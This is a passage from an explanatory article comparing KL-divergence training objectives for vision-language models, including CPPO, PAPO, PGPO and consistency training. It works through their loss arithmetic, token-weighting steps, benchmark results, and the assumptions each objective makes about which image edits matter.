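The loss also limits the incentive to inflate K₋. With τ = 1 and K₊ = 0.1, raising K₋ from 0.1 to 2 nats lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.14. Raising it from 2 to 6 nats lowers the loss by only another 0.14, whereas PAPO would reward the full 4-nat increase.

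However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two KLs. A model with K₊ = 0 and K₋ = 2 has the same loss as one with K₊ = 3 and K₋ = 5, although a harmless edit greatly changes the second model's output. Reporting K₊ and K₋ separately would show whether the model had become less sensitive to harmless edits or just more sensitive to all edits.

CPPO applies this loss only to responses that scored above their group's average, because raising the KL of a wrong answer could reinforce a misreading. Within those responses, it selects the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most when the strong edit removes information. Average accuracy was 38.6% with half of the tokens selected, 36.2% with all of them, and 31.6% with 5%. But selecting tokens by entropy can miss one that depends on the image. For example, if the edit changes two probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.90), the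 entropy stays the same although the KL is 1.76 nats.

Rezaei and colleagues also checked their edits on an untrained model. It answered 42.1% of questions correctly with the original images, between 40.7% and 41.4% with the weak edits, and 26.3% or 27.3% with the strong ones. On average, then, the weak edits barely affected accuracy and the strong edits lowered it considerably. This may not hold for every question, since a small colour change matters if the question is about colour. Accuracy under the strong edits was still more than 60% of its original level. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, but the masked image or the question itself may often have contained enough information. In such cases, raising K₋ trains the model to be less certain of an answer it can still work out.

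On seven benchmarks, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 40.0% with CPPO, 38.1% with PAPO and 37.8% with GRPO. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% with CPPO. The paper gives PAPO's average at that size as 46.8%, but the paper's figures for the individual benchmarks average 45.9%. CPPO took 39% longer to train than GRPO. GRPO still scored lower than CPPO when trained for twice as long, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the gain.

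### Using the divergence without maximising it

PGPO, the method of Ye and colleagues, avoids an unlimited reward by leaving the KL out of the objective. At each token, it measures the KL between the model's output distributions with and without the image, and uses the result only to set how much the final reward affects that token's update.

The measurements show why this might help. In responses to visual maths problems, most tokens had a KL near zero and a few had a very high KL. Numbers, geometric terms and words that no one could infer without the picture had higher values on average. When the model described photographs, words for objects it invented had a lower average KL than words for objects that were there. A low KL can therefore be a sign that the model is guessing from patterns in language. A high KL doesn't mean a word is correct, since a model can use a diagram and still misread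 it.

PGPO turns these values into weights in four steps:

1. Take ln(1 + KL) for each token, which reduces the influence of extreme values.
2. Rescale the results within the response so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Give tokens below 0.4 a weight between 0 and 1, and tokens above 0.4 a weight between 1 and 3.
4. Rescale the weights to average 1, and multiply each token's share of the reward signal by its weight.

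For a response of four tokens with KLs of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 4 nats, the final weights are about 0, 0.09, 0.47 and 3.44. Training therefore mainly reinforces the fourth token, which depended most on the image, if the answer is correct, and mainly discourages it if the answer is wrong. A mistake in the algebra would receive little correction, even if it caused the wrong answer. Because the weights are rescaled within each response, the most image-dependent token gets a high weight even if its KL is only 0.001 nats.

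Averaged over the benchmarks, PGPO scored 54.7% with the seven-billion-parameter model and 46.0% with the three-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.6% and 45.2% for PAPO. The paper's headline gain of 18.7% is in percentage points and is measured against a model with no reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues average eight answers per question, which reduces noise from sampling but not from differences between training runs, so the advantage of about one point over PAPO is uncertain.

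PGPO training did not collapse, even though the method has no entropy terms, and the average KL rose along with accuracy. The model came to depend more on the image because doing so helped it answer correctly. Measuring the KL increased training time by about 10%.

Reducing the weight of tokens with a low KL seems to matter more than boosting the others. On the MathVerse benchmark, the unweighted method scored 58.8%. Boosting alone raised this to 59.0%, reducing alone to 60.3%, and doing both to 62.1%. The settings also matter, since moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 with the same amount of boosting cut the score to 56.1%.

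### The judgement behind the sign

Consistency training lowers the KL because its designers have decided that a cue is irrelevant, while PAPO's designers raise it because they consider the hidden part of the image relevant. The algorithm can't check either decision, because the size of a KL doesn't show whether a feature is relevant or spurious.

| Edit | Effect of training on the KL | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
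|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | Lowers it | The suggestion is not evidence | The user is reporting a measurement |
| Text surrounds a harmful request | Lowers it | The request is still harmful | The text changes what the user is asking for |
| A mask hides most of the image | Raises it | The hidden part matters | The question or the visible part gives the answer |
| The image is slightly rotated | Lowers it | The answer stays the same | The question asks about the angle |

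The assumption can hold for most examples and fail for a few, so a designer should check individual pairs as well as averages. When the cue is something like a user's suggestion, training could include some prompts in which the suggestion is a useful fact that should change the answer. Without them, the model may learn to ignore everything users say about the problem.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the goal more generally. They define a consistency function that scores a set of prompts and responses together, and they recommend optimising it alongside an ordinary task loss to prevent trivial solutions. Consistency could mean giving identical answers, or it could mean that a model that accepts a statement must reject any statement that contradicts it.

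Transforming the original distribution before comparing it with the new one lets a designer specify how an answer should change, which neither minimizing nor maximizing the ordinary KL can do. Suppose a model sees a picture of two towers and gives probability 0.90 that the taller one is on the left and 0.10 that it is on the right. If someone mirrors the picture, the probabilities should swap. Minimizing the ordinary KL would train the model to keep answering "left". Maximizing it would reward the correct swap, but also any irrelevant answer that makes the distributions differ. The designer can instead swap the two original probabilities before computing the KL. If the model gives (0.10, 0.90) on the mirrored picture, the ordinary KL is 1.76 nats and the KL after swapping is zero.
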